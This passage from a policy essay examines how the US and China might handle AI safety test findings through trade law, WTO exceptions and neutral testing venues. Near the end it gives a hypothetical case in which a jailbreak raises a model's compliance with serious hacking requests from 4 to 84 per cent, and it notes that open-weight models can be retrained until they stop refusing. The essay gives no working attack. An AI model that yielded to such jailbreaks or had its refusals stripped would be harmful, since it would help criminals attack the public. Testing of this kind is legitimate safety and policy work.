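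China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but its main concern is online content. The foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the ministries that regulate AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). If an American tester sent it a finding, the association would have to ask a member to check the finding and a ministry to act on it.

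A June 2026 US executive order may narrow the gap at home, but it does less for cooperation with China. It sets up a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability and invites developers to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. Officials can act on a classified score, but they can't show it to Beijing or easily cite it in public.

Governments could let testers inform decisions without giving them control over trade. The testers would send the deciding agency a written finding that included its uncertainty and any evidence against it. The agency would then have to say publicly whether it relied on the finding. Under such a rule, outsiders would know whether CAISI's unpublished tests influenced the DeepSeek order.

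### Ending a restriction when the fault is gone

A restriction based on a fault should have a review date and a clear way to end it. Washington let Fable 5 return once it had extra safeguards, but excluded DeepSeek partly over old app flaws that US officials had apparently not retested.

China's ban on Japanese seafood shows that testing can help to lift a trade restriction but gives little protection against its return. Beijing imposed the ban in August 2023, when Japan began releasing treated water from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. A year later the two governments agreed on extra monitoring under the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Chinese scientists took their own samples. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures. That November, during a dispute about Taiwan, Japanese media reported that China had stopped the imports again on the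 grounds that more monitoring was needed.

### What trade law requires

Trade negotiators faced the same problem with food in the 1990s, when governments suspected each other of using health rules to protect their farmers. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994) requires governments to base food-safety measures on a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally, but it must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The agreement doesn't apply to AI, but its rule for provisional measures would suit a new model well, because an agency could suspend the model's use at once and would then have to keep testing it.

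Peck recounts how the United States and Canada used these rules to challenge the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. They won in 1998, when the appeal judges found that the scientific studies did not amount to an adequate risk assessment. The Europeans kept the ban anyway, and in 1999 the United States put extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. A duty to produce evidence can therefore lead to penalties for a restriction without ending it.

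The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* is closer to AI because it covers technical rules for products. It accepts national security as a legitimate aim, but a rule must treat foreign products no less favourably than similar domestic ones, restrict trade no more than necessary, and end when the circumstances behind it no longer exist. When a government requires products to pass a test, it must send applicants the results so that they can correct any faults, and it must protect confidential information. Governments should accept each other's test results where they can, if they are satisfied that the procedures give equivalent assurance. Several of the safeguards above are already part of trade law. Governments have begun to discuss AI rules in the committee that oversees the agreement, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier*, a working paper from the World Trade Institute.

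But the agreement does not cover specifications that governments set for their own purchases, so it would not help DeepSeek against the federal order. A separate WTO agreement covers government procurement, but China has not joined it.

### The security exception

Even a measure that breaks these rules may be legal under the WTO's security exception. The exception lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. According to Akin Gump's *The conundrum of the essential security exception*, most other members disagree, as does every WTO dispute panel that has considered the question.

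The panels have given governments a lot of discretion. Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* summarises three of their decisions. One panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, because the two countries' conflict was an emergency and the link to security was plausible. Another accepted Saudi measures that stopped a Qatari company from hiring lawyers, after Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar. But a third rejected the United States' security defence for requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China", because concerns about human rights in Hong Kong had not become an emergency between it and the United States.

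On that reading, Washington and Beijing would have trouble claiming an emergency over an ordinary jailbreak, especially while their presidents hold regular summits. They would have a stronger case after a serious cyberattack. *The National Security Exception in International Trade and Cybersecurity* (Garg, 2024) examines whether the exception can extend to cyberthreats, which its drafters in the 1940s did not have in mind.

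In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO judges should note a government's security claim without reviewing it. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier American idea, under which a country harmed by a security measure could seek "rebalancing". The harmed country might, for example, withdraw trade concessions of similar value while the measure stayed in place. If Washington restricted a Chinese AI model on security grounds, rebalancing would avoid an argument over whether its fears were sincere. It would also give Beijing a legal way to retaliate, and that prospect might make Washington more selective about imposing such restrictions.

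China wants judges to review American security claims. In December 2022 it complained to the WTO that American controls on chip exports were a disguised restriction on trade. It expanded the complaint in January 2025, but no panel has heard it. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) calls the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call". China has also invoked national security itself, for instance against Micron, without publishing evidence that a panel could examine.

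Neither country could count on a final ruling. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because members failed to agree on new judges, so a government that loses can block a decision by appealing it. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 such "appeals into the void". The United States made one of them after it lost the Hong Kong case.

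### Whether a downloaded model is a product

The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, and lawyers have not settled whether generative AI is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, argues for treating it as a service. A separate WTO agreement on services would then apply, and Soprana concludes that it covers AI policies to the extent that they affect trade in services. Under that agreement, a government must give foreign suppliers the same treatment as domestic ones only in the sectors it has listed. Its duty not to favour one foreign country over another is broader, and could matter if Washington banned Chinese models but allowed French ones.

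A chatbot that customers reach online fits the services agreement fairly well. WTO judges have applied that agreement to online trade in cases against both countries, over American restrictions on internet gambling and Chinese limits on the electronic distribution of music. Free model weights fit less well, because the developer may sell nothing and have no contact with the person who downloads them. A rule against hosting the model would be easier to challenge, since hosting is a paid service, but the American host would be supplying that service, not the Chinese developer. If the weights arrive inside a robot or a phone, the rules on goods clearly apply to the device.

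WTO members also agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but that agreement lapsed in March 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026) points out that its expiry does not automatically lead to tariffs. The agreement never prevented a government from banning a download.

Trade law is therefore unlikely to decide a dispute over an open-weight model. The two governments could still copy trade law's wording into their own agreement, including the duty to give evidence, the right to reply and the duty to end a measure that has lost its purpose.

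### Where a neutral test could take place

Finding a host is difficult because the two governments prefer different institutions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that leading figures in American AI policy have been sceptical of global governance, while Chinese leaders support multilateral work. The table lists the objections each candidate host would probably face.

| Host | What it could offer | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
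|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's government testers | Experience of leading joint tests | China could put pressure on a small trading country | They belong to a testers' network without China |
| The international testers' network | Written methods and several laboratories | It would have to admit Chinese testers | China did not help to write its methods |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Support from Beijing | China founded it and hosts it | Few |
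| The UN's scientific panel on AI | Experts from many countries | Opposition to a UN role in governing AI | Few, though it has no test laboratory |

Singapore looks the most promising for a small trial. If the trial used one American and one Chinese open-weight model, neither company would have to hand over secrets. Britain has more testing experience, but Beijing would see it as an American partner.

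The people chosen to handle a dispute would matter as much as the place. The food-safety agreement says that a panel should choose its scientific advisers in consultation with both sides. Later in the hormone dispute, appeal judges criticised a panel for consulting two scientists who had helped write the international assessments that the Europeans were contesting. By the same logic, nobody who wrote CAISI's or CAICT's tests should referee a dispute about them.

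Instead of sharing a laboratory, the two countries could have a referee send each side's testers the same set of models, some with planted weaknesses, and publish how many of those weaknesses each team found. Laboratories that test for chemical weapons regularly take proficiency tests like this, and some in both China and the United States have qualified. The results would show whether each side's testers were competent, but competent testers could still choose which of their findings to publish.

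### One jailbreak, with the rules and without them

Suppose CAISI plans to test how often models comply with requests for help with serious hacking, and announces beforehand that a rate above 20 per cent will count as a failure for any model. It then sends 500 such requests to a new Chinese open-weight model, which complies with 20 (4 per cent). When the testers add a jailbreak, the model complies with 420 (84 per cent). Under the same attack, an American open-weight model complies with 390 (78 per cent) and a closed American model with 60 (12 per cent).

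| Day | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CAISI privately sends the jailbreak to all three developers | CAISI reports the Chinese result to the Commerce Department |
| 3 | The developers reproduce the failure | The department publishes the Chinese score and calls the model dangerous |
| 14 | CAISI publishes all three scores with the developers' replies | The Chinese developer disputes the test without having seen it |
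| 60 | The two open-weight developers release repaired versions | Agencies ban all the company's products |
| 90 | CAISI publishes the jailbreak and its new results | Beijing warns companies against an American product |
| 180 | Officials review any restriction | The ban continues with no review date |

Without rules, events would not necessarily go that badly, but the public warning and the ban on all the company's products both have precedents in the DeepSeek case.

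Suppose the repaired Chinese model complies with 45 of the 500 requests, or 9 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The repaired American open-weight model still complies with 150, or 30 per cent. Under its own rule, Washington should clear the Chinese model on this test and restrict the American one. Officials would face heavy pressure to move the pass mark or find another reason to exclude the Chinese model. If they kept to the rule, Beijing would have much better evidence of Washington's good faith than any statement.

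Any restriction should also cover only the uses where the fault matters. Weak refusals matter when an agency offers the public a chatbot, because a stranger could use it to get help with a crime, but they matter much less when trained staff use the model to sort documents. No restriction on agencies would stop criminals who already have the weights, since they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. CAISI's result would therefore support a rule that agencies must not offer the unrepaired version to the public without additional filters, but not a ban on everything the developer makes.

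The same timetable would work if CAICT found the weakness in an American open-weight model. If the model were closed, its developer could repair the service for all users at once. But if the model were Claude, CAICT would first need Anthropic's permission to test it.
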